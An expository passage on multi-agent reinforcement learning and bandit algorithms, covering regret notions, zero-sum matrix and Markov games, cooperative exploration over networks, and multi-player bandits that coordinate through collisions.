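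Limiting the opponent's memory does not guarantee efficient learning. An opponent that ignores the learner's past but changes its own behaviour arbitrarily between episodes can force the learner to play a number of episodes exponential in the episode's length. Even an opponent with a short memory and a fixed way of responding can force the learner to try nearly every policy, and with 2 actions, 4 states and 5 steps there are already 2^20, or about a million, deterministic policies. Nguyen-Tang and Arora obtain policy regret of order √T by also assuming that the opponent is "consistent", meaning that it responds similarly to similar strategies. An opponent that severely punishes a single small deviation is not consistent.

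### What no-regret play by everyone implies

Low external regret leads to an approximate equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose each player's external regret is at most ε per round. The first player's average reward is then within ε of the most that any strategy could earn against the second player's average strategy. Likewise, the second player's average loss is within ε of the smallest possible loss against the first player's average strategy. The first player's average reward equals the second player's average loss, so neither player could gain more than 2ε by deviating from the pair of average strategies. That pair is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium, although the players' strategies in any given round may be far from equilibrium.

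In other games, no-regret play by everyone guarantees only that the long-run frequencies of joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are distributions over joint actions under which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. In the stag hunt, suppose both players hunt stag in odd rounds and hare in even rounds. Each earns 3.5 on average. If one player kept alternating, the other would average 2 by always hunting stag and 3 by always hunting hare, so neither has any external regret. Yet the pair has not settled on always hunting stag or always hunting hare.

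In the Prisoner's Dilemma the implication is stronger. Each time a player chooses H, it gives up 0.4 compared with L if the partner plays H, and 0.3 if the partner plays L. Players whose external regret per round tends to zero must therefore defect in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Douglas and colleagues proved that two copies of a deterministic rule always end in mutual cooperation, where each accumulates 0.4 of external regret per round. If the rule is UCB1, this is consistent with its logarithmic regret bound, which applies to fixed reward distributions and so does not limit external regret against another learner.

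Zero-sum games also allow a third benchmark, the value of the game. This is the highest average reward a player can guarantee with a randomised strategy, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0. Nash regret is T times the value, minus the total reward the learner earned, and it never exceeds external regret.

Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*, argue that Nash regret suits self-interested opponents better than external regret does. For rock-paper-scissors, they show that an opponent can force external regret of order √T on any learner whose own external regret is small, but that the opponent loses an amount proportional to T in doing so. They compare this opponent to a firm that could have half a market but gives its rival 75%, just so that the rival regrets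 not having taken more. A learner judged by Nash regret can ignore such an opponent. However, a learner with zero Nash regret may also fail to exploit a weak opponent. Against a player who never chooses rock, playing rock a third of the time and scissors otherwise earns 1/3 per round, but a learner who earns 0 still has zero Nash regret.

### UCB for zero-sum matrix games

The stag hunter's estimate failed because it mixed the game's payoffs with the partner's behavior. A joint-action learner avoids this by averaging the payoffs separately for each pair of actions. Its average for "both hunt stag" is 4 before and after the partner's switch, and Hoeffding's inequality holds again for each cell of the payoff table. The partner's next move is still uncertain, and bounds on the payoffs don't cover that uncertainty. In a zero-sum game, the learner can handle it by choosing the strategy that does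 best against the worst the opponent can do.

O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, turned this idea into an algorithm. The learner has k actions and the opponent m, the payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and after each round the learner sees the opponent's action and a noisy payoff. It scores every cell (i, j) of the table by

average(i, j) + √(2 ln(2T²mk) / max(1, n(i, j))),

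where n(i, j) is the number of times the players have landed in that cell. It then treats the scores as if they were the true payoffs, computes the randomised strategy that guarantees the most in that game, and draws its action from it. Because of that draw, the algorithm is usually not a deterministic rule in the sense used for UCB1, although the history fixes the probabilities.

O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that the Nash regret is at most of order √(mkT ln T) against any opponent, including one that knows the payoff table and always plays the best reply to the learner's current strategy. The proof has three steps:

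- With high probability, every score is at least as high as the true payoff, so the optimistic game is worth at least as much to the learner as the true one.
- The learner's strategy guarantees it the value of the optimistic game if the scores are right. Any shortfall in the true game can therefore come only from the scores being too high in the cells the players actually reach, and the size of that error is of the order of the bonus.
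- A cell's bonus shrinks with each visit, so the errors add up to about √(n ln T) in a cell visited n times. Summing over all mk cells gives the bound.

An opponent can therefore hurt the learner only by leading it to a cell whose score was too high, and each such visit corrects that score.

Thompson sampling lacks this protection. O'Donoghue and colleagues show why with the following game, where the entries are the learner's payoffs:

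| | Learner plays 1 | Learner plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponent plays 1** | r | 0 |
| **Opponent plays 2** | 0 | −1 |

The learner knows every payoff except r, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If r is 1, action 1 is better whatever the opponent does. If r is −1, the learner's safest strategy is to toss a fair coin. Suppose that r is 1 and that the opponent, who knows this, always plays its action 2. The players then never reach the cell containing r, so the learner never finds out its value. In each round, Thompson sampling draws r = −1 with probability 1/2, and when it does, it picks action 2 with probability 1/2. It therefore loses a payoff of 1 in a quarter of rounds on average, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

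A learner that assumes r = 1 until it sees otherwise always plays action 1 and loses nothing. If r had been −1, the opponent could have gained from this only by playing its own action 1, which would have revealed r. Thompson sampling is optimistic only on average, and an informed opponent can gain in the rounds when its draw is too pessimistic. The example requires an informed opponent, and O'Donoghue and colleagues do not rule out that Thompson sampling does well against a copy of itself with the same information.

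Matrix UCB is not the best possible algorithm either. Maiti and colleagues tested it on a table with 2/3 and 1/3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At the equilibrium, both players choose their first action a third of the time, and the game is worth 2/9 to the learner. The opponent plays close to this equilibrium for about half of the T rounds, so the players land in the (2, 2) cell about four times as often as in the (1, 1) cell. The two cells therefore get different bonuses, and the optimistic game has a slightly different equilibrium from the true one. The learner ends up choosing its first action with probability about √(ln T / T) below 1/3, and the opponent then switches to the best reply to this strategy.

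The learner loses little in each round but corrects its strategy too slowly. New visits move the probability by only about T^(−3/2) per round, so the error lasts for a constant fraction of the game and the regret reaches order √(T ln T). More precise estimates alone would not solve the problem. Maiti and colleagues show that a learner that sees noisy payoffs for the whole table after each round and plays the equilibrium of its averages can also lose order √T.

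Their own algorithm reacts to the opponent's moves. It first plays the equilibrium of the estimated table, for a number of rounds proportional to ln T, until it has identified which actions the true equilibrium uses. It then keeps its strategy within a small box around the estimated equilibrium and after each round takes a step of about 1/T towards the actions that would have done better against the opponent's last move. If the opponent exploits an error in the strategy, these steps move the learner towards the true equilibrium; otherwise the learner earns at least the value of the game. The Nash regret is at most of order (ln T)², divided by a constant that depends on the table.

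This result covers tables of any size only if the learner sees a noisy version of the whole table after each round. If the learner sees only the payoff of the cell played, the result covers only games with two actions per player. The constant in the regret bound can grow exponentially with the number of actions the equilibrium uses, although regret did not grow that fast in experiments with up to 100 such actions. The improvement also applies only to Nash regret. When the equilibrium of a two-by-two game is fully mixed, an opponent can force external regret of order √T even on a learner that knows the table exactly.

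A simpler approach works if one algorithm controls both players and the game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. The algorithm in *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis, 2025) samples all pairs of actions and drops those from which, according to its estimates, one player would gain noticeably by deviating. Its regret is of order ln(TΔ²)/Δ, where Δ is a gap like the one between arms in a bandit. The method does not apply to rock-paper-scissors, which has no equilibrium without randomising.

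### From one table to many states

In a Markov game, the players' joint action determines both the reward and the next state, so the learner needs bounds on long-run values as well as on immediate payoffs. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) studies zero-sum Markov games in which one algorithm controls both players during training. The game has S states, and each episode has H steps. The max-player chooses among A actions to maximize the total reward, and the min-player chooses among B actions to minimize it.

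Their first algorithm, optimistic Nash Q-learning, extends the UCB Q-learning of Jin and colleagues. For every state s and pair of actions (a, b), it keeps an upper estimate that starts at H and a lower estimate that starts at 0. Each step of play goes as follows.

1. The players draw a pair of actions from the current joint strategy for s and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. The algorithm moves the upper estimate towards r plus the upper value of s′ plus a bonus, and the lower estimate towards r plus the lower value of s′ minus the same bonus. The learning rate and the size of the bonus are the same as in the single-agent version.
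3. It computes a new joint strategy for s by solving an optimistic game. In this game, the max-player is paid according to the upper estimates and the min-player according to the lower ones.
4. The average upper and lower estimates under the new strategy become the upper and lower values of s.

In step 3, each player uses optimistic estimates of its own payoffs, so the optimistic game is not zero-sum even though the real one is. Finding a Nash equilibrium of such a game can be computationally intractable, so Bai and colleagues instead use a coarse correlated equilibrium, which they can compute quickly with a linear program.

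With high probability, the true value of the game stays between the upper and lower values throughout training, and the average gap between them after K episodes is of order √(H⁵SAB/K). The players can therefore estimate the game's value, but they still lack a good strategy, because the strategies used in training may do badly against an opponent who tries to exploit them. Bai and colleagues address this by constructing a certified policy. The player picks a past episode at random and uses its strategy for the current step. It then picks at random from the earlier visits to the same state and pair of actions, favoring recent ones, and continues with the strategy from that episode. The resulting policy is within ε of an equilibrium after about H⁵SAB/ε² episodes, but the player must store the strategies from every training episode.

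The factor AB is there because the algorithm has to visit every pair of actions. If each player has 100 actions, there are 10,000 pairs per state. A table of joint actions for five players with ten actions each has 100,000 entries.

Nash V-learning, the second algorithm, does not need the table. Each player keeps one value estimate per state and runs a separate bandit algorithm over its own actions in each state. After an action, the player updates the state's value with a bonus, as before, and assigns the action a loss that is higher when the reward and the value of the next state are lower. It divides this loss by roughly the probability of choosing that action, so that the few trials of a rarely chosen action count for more. In the next strategy, each action's probability falls exponentially with its accumulated loss. This is softmax exploration with a guarantee that holds against any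 sequence of moves by the opponent, including an opponent that is learning.

Because that guarantee doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has, the cost grows with the sum of the action counts:

| | Episodes needed, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| Nash Q-learning | H⁵SAB/ε² |
| Nash V-learning | H⁶S(A + B)/ε² |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | H³S(A + B)/ε² |

When each player has 100 actions and episodes last 5 steps, V-learning's bound is a tenth of Q-learning's. V-learning's bound has an extra factor of H, the number of steps per episode, so it can be larger than Q-learning's when there are few actions and many steps. A later adjustment to one of V-learning's parameters removes that factor.

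### An opponent whose actions are unseen

Both algorithms must control both players during training. Learning is harder against an opponent the learner doesn't control, particularly if the learner sees only its own rewards and the resulting states, a setting researchers call an uninformed Markov game. A transmitter that shares radio channels with others may be in this position.

Low external regret is not a realistic goal here. Bai and colleagues prove that no learner can achieve it efficiently, even one that sees the opponent's actions, unless there is an efficient algorithm for learning parity with noise. That problem is to recover a hidden set of bits from noisy reports of whether their sum is odd or even, and cryptographers rely on it being hard. The same hardness result rules out finding an equilibrium in Markov games by running an efficient no-regret algorithm for each player and averaging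 their strategies, as one can in matrix games.

If the opponent's actions are hidden, unlimited computing power does not help either. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) constructs a harder version of the combination lock that defeats epsilon-greedy Q-learning, with H bits to guess. The opponent scrambles the states at random in each episode, so the learner cannot tell from them whether it is on the right path. With 20 steps (H = 20), the problem is as hard as a bandit with about a million arms. External regret after K episodes is at least of order min(√(2^H K), K).

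Tian and colleagues therefore use Nash-value regret, which compares the learner with the value of the game. Their algorithm is a version of V-learning with a learning rate of (GH + 1)/(GH + t), where a larger G gives recent data more weight. The main terms of the regret bound are √(GH⁵SAK) and KH/G. With the original setting, G = 1, the second term grows linearly in K, so the bound is useless. Setting G to about K^(1/3) balances the two terms and gives regret of order K^(2/3).

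The bound does not depend on the number of actions the opponent has. This matters most when there are many opponents, because the learner can treat them as one opponent that chooses a joint action, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of opponents.

The best known lower bound was of order √K, and the gap remained open for six years. In February 2026, *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues) narrowed it for opponents that do not change much. The paper replaced the usual benchmark, the value of the game, with the value the game would have if the opponent could use only the strategies it actually played. The new benchmark is at least as demanding, and regret measured against it equals external regret when the opponent never changes. If the opponent switches strategy L times, the paper's algorithm has regret of at most order √(LK),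 without knowing L in advance. In the worst case the regret is still of order K^(2/3).

In *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (November 2026), Liu, Luo and colleagues proved a regret bound of order H^(3/2) S √(AK) against any opponent, which is optimal in the number of episodes, K. For a million episodes, √K is 1,000 and K^(2/3) is 10,000.

They also explain that V-learning gets stuck at the higher rate because of the stag hunter's problem. Take a game of two steps in which the learner always passes through a state s at the second step. The opponent sets the loss at s to 0 for the first 990,000 episodes and to 1 for the last 10,000. The running average of this loss only reaches 0.01 by the end, so the part of the algorithm that makes the first-step choice receives a total estimated loss of at most 100 over the last phase, when the true loss is 10,000.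 Forgetting faster shrinks this lag but makes the estimates noisier. An algorithm that restarts its estimates every W episodes loses about W to the lag and about K/√W to noise, and the best compromise is W = K^(2/3), with a loss of the same order.

Instead of running averages, the new algorithm keeps a large collection of candidate tables, each of which predicts the future loss from every state, and a separate strategy for each table. After each episode, it shifts weight towards the candidates that the total observed loss supports. The collection can contain up to (HK + 1)^S tables, which is about 10^33 for 2 steps, 1,000 episodes and 10 states. The result therefore shows that the data are sufficient for √K regret, but whether an efficient algorithm can achieve it is an open problem.

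### Exploring outcomes that no equilibrium contains

When neither player knows what a joint action leads to, optimistic Nash Q-learning assumes that the result is excellent for both, which gives them a reason to try it together. Loftin, Saha and colleagues (2021) point out in *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that no outcome of a zero-sum game can be excellent for both players, and that searching for one can waste most of the training.

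They illustrate this with a zero-sum variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 0.5 at the other's expense, while mutual cooperation gives the row player an unknown amount x between −1 and 1 and the column player −x. Suppose the algorithm has tried every combination except mutual cooperation. It assumes that mutual cooperation gives each player 1, which is more than the 0.5 from defecting, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the optimistic game and the algorithm may try it next.

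The trial cannot be useful, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium whatever x is, and the players could have worked this out without observing x. The row player would keep cooperating only if x were at least 0.5, but then the column player would get −0.5 or less and prefer to defect.

Optimism about both players' rewards wastes one round in a matrix game, but it can waste a great many in a game with many states. Loftin and colleagues show this with a "decoy task" game, in which the max-player chooses one of several difficult tasks. In all but one of them, the min-player can immediately end the game in a tie, so the max-player gains nothing by learning to solve these decoys. An optimistic algorithm still tries to solve them all, because it assumes that the min-player also stands to gain from letting the max-player finish.

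Loftin and colleagues call an algorithm strategically efficient if each player's exploration strategy is part of a Nash equilibrium of at least one game consistent with the data so far. In their algorithm, Strategic ULCB, each player chooses the strategy that guarantees it the best result under its own optimistic estimates, as the learner does in matrix UCB. The algorithm keeps separate strategies for evaluation because it may leave large parts of the game unexplored. Its worst-case bound after K episodes is of order √(KH⁴S²AB), about the same as for the jointly optimistic algorithm it modifies. Loftin and colleagues prove strategic efficiency only for games with deterministic transitions, and expect it to hold approximately in other games.

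In experiments with 10, 30 and 50 decoys, each a 20-by-20 grid that random exploration would almost never solve, the optimistic algorithms needed samples roughly in proportion to the number of decoys. The strategic versions needed nearly the same number of samples in all three cases. The decoy game is designed to favour the strategic versions, but they also learned faster in turn-based two-player games with random payoffs, which had no parts designed to be irrelevant.

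The criticism depends on the game being zero-sum. In the stag hunt, an untried joint action can be excellent for both players, and two hunters who assumed it was would try stag together.

### Reaching an equilibrium does not settle which one

All equilibria of a zero-sum game give the players the same expected rewards, so a single number can serve as the benchmark for matrix UCB, Nash Q-learning and V-learning. In the stag hunt, by contrast, the stag convention gives each player 4 and the hare convention gives each player 3. A third equilibrium, in which each player hunts stag with probability 3/4, also gives each player 3 on average.

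Tian and colleagues extend their regret bound to games of this kind by comparing the learner's reward with the reward it could guarantee even if all the other players conspired against it. In the stag hunt that reward is 3, so an agent that always hunts hare has no regret by this measure, even if its partner was willing to hunt stag. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.3, the guaranteed reward is 0.3 per round, which an agent secures by always defecting.

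Learners that know the payoffs exactly may still not know which equilibrium to play. Suppose two joint-action learners have tried all four joint actions of the stag hunt so often that their confidence intervals have almost zero width. Both can compute the equilibria, but if one plays stag and the other plays hare, the first earns 0 and the second earns 3. To do better, they need matching expectations about each other, which they form from the moves they saw while exploring.

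## Teams that share one set of options

Suppose ten newcomers arrive in the town with the two cafés and want the highest total score across all their lunches. Their interests don't conflict, but they can waste lunches by separately learning what another has already found out, or by all trying the same café at once. If the cafés are so small that two diners who arrive together both go hungry, the newcomers also have to work out who goes where.

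### Pooling estimates over a network

Ten diners who run UCB without sharing their scores make about ten times as many visits to the worse café, in total, as one diner would alone. A planner who saw every score would need only about as many visits as one diner, because the Lai–Robbins bound then applies to the team's total visits to that café. Landgren, Srivastava and Leonard (2021), in *Distributed cooperative decision making in multi-agent multi-armed bandits*, asked how close a team can come to the planner's performance when each agent communicates only with its neighbours in a network.

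For every arm, each agent keeps two numbers, ŝ and n̂. They estimate the team's total reward from the arm and its total number of pulls, both divided by the number of agents M. In each round the agent

1. adds its own new reward to ŝ and its own new pull to n̂ for the arm it chose;
2. replaces both numbers with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' numbers;
3. takes ŝ/n̂ as its estimate of the arm's mean.

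In step 2, each agent gives every neighbour's value the same small weight and its own value the rest. For example, if three agents are connected in a line, A–B–C, with a weight of 1/3 per neighbour, and A alone pulls some arm once, their values of n̂ after averaging are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. A round later they are 5/9, 1/3 and 1/9, and they approach 1/3 each, the correct figure for one pull shared among three agents.

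The cooperative UCB rule, coop-UCB2, then picks the arm with the highest value of

ŝ/n̂ + σ √( (2γ/G) × (n̂ + f(t)) / (M n̂) × ln t / n̂ ).

Here σ measures the noise in the rewards, γ is a constant above 1 and G is a constant between 0 and 1. For large n̂ the bonus is close to σ √(2γ ln t / (G M n̂)), which is an ordinary UCB bonus with the whole team's pull count, M n̂, in place of the agent's own. The function f allows for the delay as news spreads through the network. An exact confidence bound would include a number that depends on the agent's position in the network, which the agent does not know. Since f grows without limit, though more slowly than ln t, it eventually exceeds that number in any connected network. The agents therefore need to know M but not who is linked to whom.

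Landgren and colleagues prove that in the long run the whole team pulls a worse arm at most about 8σ²γ ln T / Δ² times. For rewards between 0 and 1 (σ = 1/2) and a gap of 0.1, that is about 200 ln T pulls for the team, however many agents it has. The network affects only a term that does not grow with T. Part of that term is the index

ε = √M × Σ |λ| / (1 − |λ|),

where the sum runs over the eigenvalues λ of the matrix of averaging weights, leaving out the largest, which is 1. No agent's n̂ is ever further than ε from the true figure. For the line of three agents the other eigenvalues are 2/3 and 0, so ε is about 3.5. If A and C also talk to each other, every agent averages all three numbers at once and ε is 0.

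In simulations on five small networks, ranking them by ε gave the same order as ranking them by average regret. The star, in which every other agent talks only to a central one, did poorly as a group, yet its central agent had less regret than the best agent in a network where all agents talk to each other. The agents at the edge did most of the exploring, and the central agent benefited from their results.

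### Spreading out

Sharing all data creates a problem if the agents act at the same time. UCB is deterministic, so a hundred agents that see the same data and break ties the same way all choose the same arm.

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, show how much exploration a team can waste when its agents share data and all choose optimistically. In their "parallel chains" problem, each agent picks one of ten chains, walks to its end and receives a reward. The agents start at random times, share everything they observe and begin with the same belief about each chain, that its value has a mean of 0 and a variance of 100 plus the chain's number. The noise in each reward has a variance of only 1. An optimistic agent goes to chain 10, where the uncertainty is slightly greater, and so does every other agent that sets out before the first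 reward arrives. The first reward cuts the standard deviation for chain 10 from about 10.5 to 1. Ninety-nine more cut it to 0.1, which is of little use while no agent has tried the other nine chains.

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy ask three things of agents that explore together:

- *adaptivity*: they respond to new data as it arrives;
- *commitment*: they carry through a plan that takes several steps to yield information;
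- *diversity*: they divide the things to be learned among themselves.

Thompson sampling provides the diversity that optimistic agents lack, but an agent that draws a new sample at every step does not commit to a course of action. In a second problem, an agent starts in the middle of a chain of 100 points and knows only that one end carries a large reward and the other a large penalty. If it guesses again at each step which end has the reward, it wanders back and forth. A random walk of 150 steps typically finishes about 12 steps from its starting point, and the ends of the chain are about 50 steps away.

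Seed sampling meets all three requirements. Each agent draws random numbers once, at the start, and keeps them. For the parallel chains it draws one number z per chain from a standard normal distribution, and at every step it rates a chain at

(current shared mean) + z × (current shared standard deviation).

An agent whose z for chain 3 is 1.5 first rates that chain at about 15. If a teammate then reports a reward of 4, the rating drops to about 5.5. Different seeds send agents to different chains. Because each agent's seed stays constant, the agent doesn't switch chains at random, but its ratings still change with the data. In another version, each agent adds its own fixed noise to every reward in the shared record and fits a model to the result. *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Van Roy, 2018) combined seed sampling with randomised value functions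 to handle larger problems.

On the parallel chains, 100 agents using seed sampling had the same regret per agent as 100,000 optimistic agents. That example is designed so that agents do badly when they crowd onto the same options. The difference was smaller on random networks of 100 points, where 10,000 agents looked for the most rewarding ten-step path. There, optimistic agents had 50% more regret than agents using seed sampling, and agents that resampled at every step had 191% more. These results come from simulations, and Dimakopoulou and Van Roy left a theory of seeding to later work. Seed sampling also assumes that all agents face the same environment, an assumption that *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) drops.

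### Two players on one arm

Bunching wastes information in the parallel chains. It costs the reward itself when players who pick the same arm in the same round all receive nothing, as when two radio transmitters use the same channel and destroy each other's signal. (In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, identical choices can help the players.)

Suppose two players share two arms with mean rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, and both receive 0 if they choose the same arm. With one player on each arm, they earn a total of 1.7 per round on average. If both run UCB1 and break ties in the same order, they collide on the first arm in round 1 and on the second in round 2. Their records stay identical, so they collide in every later round too. They earn 0, and each player estimates both arms' mean rewards as 0. If each player chose an arm by tossing a coin, they would collide in half of the rounds and earn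 0.85 per round on average.

Random tie-breaking and noisy rewards can lead players to different options, but they don't guarantee it. Boursier and Perchet (2022) report in *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* that players who each run UCB and ignore the others do well on average in simulations, but in some runs their regret appears to grow in proportion to T. This linear regret has been proved only for idealised computers with infinite precision.

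The simplest solution is to have the player with rank k aim for the k-th best arm, but this requires someone to assign the players distinct ranks in advance. In a second algorithm by Landgren and colleagues, each player lists the k arms with the highest upper confidence bounds, then plays the one on the list with the lowest *lower* bound, which is its best guess at the k-th best arm. The players can also rotate through the best arms in a fixed order, so that each earns the same.

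### Finding a seat at random

*Multi-Player Bandits* (Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak, 2015) presents Musical Chairs, an algorithm that does not use ranks. Its players cannot communicate and are not told how many others there are, but each can detect its own collisions.

1. For a fixed number of rounds, every player chooses arms uniformly at random and averages the rewards from rounds without a collision.
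2. Each player works out the number of players N from its collisions. With K arms, the chance of avoiding everyone else in a round is (1 − 1/K)^(N−1). A player with ten arms who avoids collisions in 66% of rounds calculates ln 0.66 / ln 0.9 + 1 ≈ 4.9 and concludes that there are five players.
3. Each player picks at random among the N arms that look best. As soon as it has a round without a collision, it stays on that arm for good.

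In the two-arm example, the players pick different arms with probability 1/2 in each round of step 3, so on average they collide once before they settle on different arms.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the players learn the right arms and the right N, and their expected regret is then at most T₀N + 2e²N², where T₀ is the length of the random phase. This bound does not depend on T. It is consistent with the Lai–Robbins bound because, with probability up to δ, the players may settle on the wrong arms permanently. For five players, ten arms, δ = 0.01 and a gap of just over 0.1 between the fifth and sixth best arms, T₀ is about 170,000 rounds, so the regret bound is about 850,000 for the random phase plus 370 for finding seats. The players need a lower bound on that gap to set T₀.

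If players come and go, Rosenski and colleagues restart the procedure at regular intervals on a shared clock. When at most x players enter or leave, regret is of order √(xT), up to logarithmic factors.

Seat-finding is harder when a player cannot tell a collision from an ordinary reward of 0. A player on an arm that rarely gives a reward may take a long time to notice that it is alone. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Multi-Player Bandits without Collision Sensing Information* (2021) avoids poor arms. The players first find one good arm, then compete for K "virtual" copies of it, which amount to turns at using the arm. A player that gets a reward on a turn keeps that turn, and the turn's number becomes the player's rank.

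### Collisions as signals

A player that can detect collisions can also receive messages through them. Boursier and Perchet (2018) used this idea in *SIC-MMAB*, an algorithm for players who all start in the same round and number the arms the same way.

1. The players run random seat-finding for about K ln T rounds. They then move through the arms in a set pattern in which the players seated on arms k and k′ collide after exactly k + k′ steps. From its collisions, each player learns how many players there are and where it stands among them. Players on arms 5, 7 and 2 get ranks 2, 3 and 1.
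2. In exploration phase p, the players cycle through the arms one behind another, without colliding, until each has pulled every arm 2^p times.
3. They take turns to report their totals in binary. To send a 1, a player pulls the receiver's arm and causes a collision; to send a 0, it stays on its own. A total of 5 is 101 in binary, so the receiver notices a collision, then none, then another.
4. With everyone's data in hand, all the players accept the arms that are clearly among the best and drop those that clearly are not. They assign each accepted arm to one player by rank, and the rest return to step 2.

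Players soon spend far fewer rounds on reports than on exploration. With three players, phase 10 takes 1,024 rounds of exploration per arm and 66 rounds of signalling, while phase 15 takes 32,768 rounds of exploration per arm and 96 of signalling.

The main part of the regret is of order Σ ln T / (μ_M − μ_k), summed over the arms k outside the best M, where μ_M is the mean of the M-th best arm. A planner who controlled all the players could improve on this by only a constant factor. Seat-finding adds a term of order KM ln T, and signalling adds one that grows much more slowly with T. Earlier lower bounds had suggested that players without a planner must incur M times as much regret. Boursier and Perchet's survey explains that this holds only for players who make no use of their collisions. It also describes DPE1 (2020), in which one leader explores, the others play the arms that currently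 look best, and the leader signals when those arms change. DPE1 matches the planner's bound exactly in the long run.

Signals matter even more when an arm's value differs from player to player. Suppose player 1 earns 0.9 on arm A and 0.8 on arm B, while player 2 earns 0.7 on A and 0.1 on B. They earn 1.0 together with player 1 on A and player 2 on B, and 1.5 if they swap. But neither can switch alone without colliding, and player 1 would earn less after the swap. Both players rank A above B, so they have to compare actual values to find the better arrangement. BEACON, a 2021 algorithm in the same survey, gets close to the planner's guarantee by signalling only the changes in each player's estimates.

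Boursier and Perchet call their own method "hacking" the model, and they doubt that it would work in a real radio network, where devices do not all start at once. They add in their survey that the reward lost to signalling, though small in T, is large when there are many players and channels. A simpler rule, UCB, has already worked in a field test in the French city of Rennes, where a device that used it to choose among three radio channels had twice the transmission rate of devices that chose at random after only 129 transmissions.

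Other work weakens the assumptions. In *An Instance-Dependent Analysis for the Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit* (2021), players are not told when they collide and instead infer collisions from unusually low rewards. *Non-Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) lets the rewards change arbitrarily over time and proves regret of order √T for two players who can see their collisions.

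### Coordination without signals

*Coordination without communication* (Bubeck and Budzinski, 2020) shows that two players choosing among three arms can avoid collisions without any signals. The players agree on a plan beforehand. After that, each sees only its own results and cannot tell a collision from a low reward that occurred by chance.

If Alice takes the best arm and Bob the second best, they may choose the same arm when two arms are nearly equal, because their separate samples may rank those arms differently. Bubeck and Budzinski therefore look for a plan in which a small disagreement never causes a collision. Suppose Alice and Bob play arms 3 and 1 when arm 2 looks worst, arms 2 and 1 when arm 3 looks worst, and arms 3 and 2 when arm 1 looks worst. The first case differs from each of the others in only one player's arm, so they don't collide if one player follows the first case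 and the other follows the second or third. But if Alice thinks arm 3 is worst and Bob thinks arm 1 is, both play arm 2.

Their solution is to let the players swap arms gradually, at a randomly placed cut within the region where arm 3 looks worst:

| What the estimates suggest | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 2 is worst | 3 | 1 |
| Arm 3 is worst, before the cut | 2 | 1 |
| Just before the cut | 3 | 1 |
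| Just after the cut | 3 | 2 |
| Arm 3 is worst, after the cut | 1 | 2 |
| Arm 1 is worst | 3 | 2 |

Only one player changes arms from each row to the next, and from the last row back to the first, so the players still play different arms if their estimates fall in neighbouring rows. Alice plays the worst arm near the cut, which loses some reward, but the strip around the cut narrows as evidence builds up. Both players must know where the cut is. It has to be random because, for any fixed cut, there are arms whose true means lie right beside it. The players can choose it using a public source of randomness such as the weather, as long as the arms' means do not depend on that source.

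With probability at least 1 − 1/T the players never collide, and their expected regret is at most 2^20 √(T ln T). The constant is about a million, so the bound falls below the largest possible loss, 2 per round, only after some eight trillion rounds. The theorem matters for its growth rate, since the best earlier bound for this setting was of order T^(3/4). Bubeck and Budzinski also give a strategy that needs no shared randomness and has regret of the same order, but it uses collisions as signals.

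Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke (2020), in *Cooperative and Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit*, extended the result to any number of players m and arms K, with regret of order mK^(11/2) √(T ln T). With ten arms, the factor K^(11/2) alone exceeds 300,000.

### The assignment as a convention

The two-arm example has two good assignments, one with player 1 on the better arm and one with player 2 there, and both give a total of 1.7. Each meets Lewis's first definition of a convention, provided the players expect each other to keep to it. If one player moves to the other's arm, both get nothing. The players only need to end up in the same assignment, and the methods differ in how much the players must agree on in advance.

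| Method | Agreed beforehand | What a player must see | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranks | each player's rank, number of players | own rewards | grows like ln T |
| Musical Chairs | starting round, length of the random phase | own rewards and collisions | constant, with probability 1 − δ |
| SIC-MMAB | starting round, numbering of arms, T, signalling code | own rewards and collisions | grows like ln T |
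| Bubeck and Budzinski | who is Alice, numbering of arms, the random cut | own rewards | at most of order √(T ln T), whatever the means |

The players agree directly on who gets which place only when they use fixed ranks. In Musical Chairs, chance decides who gets which place, but the guarantee still holds only if every player runs the same algorithm. Each method therefore requires the players to agree in advance on how places will be assigned.

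### Seeing actions but not rewards

In a different kind of team problem, the players' joint action determines the reward, and each player sees the others' actions. *Optimal Cooperative Multiplayer Learning Bandits with Noisy Rewards and No Communication* (Chang and Lu, 2023) studies the case in which each player gets its own noisy copy of the reward and cannot share it. If each player aimed for the joint action that looked best in its own data, player 1 might play its part of (1,1) while player 2 played its part of (2,2), resulting in (1,2), which neither was aiming for.

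The mUCB-Intervals algorithm starts from a list of all joint actions in an agreed order. The players repeatedly work through the list, and each keeps a confidence interval for every entry. Suppose that (1,1) is next and that player 1's interval for it lies entirely below its interval for (2,1). Player 1 then plays 2 instead of 1. Player 2 sees the deviation, and both remove (1,1) from their lists. The players thus communicate through visible deviations, as they do through collisions in SIC-MMAB, and their lists always stay identical.

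Regret is of order Σ ln T / Δ, summed over the joint actions, where Δ is the gap between each one and the best. A large team can have very many joint actions, which makes this sum long, and the players must try each one at least once. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, the algorithm beat an earlier one, mDSEE, by a wide margin, but mDSEE also works when players cannot see each other's actions.

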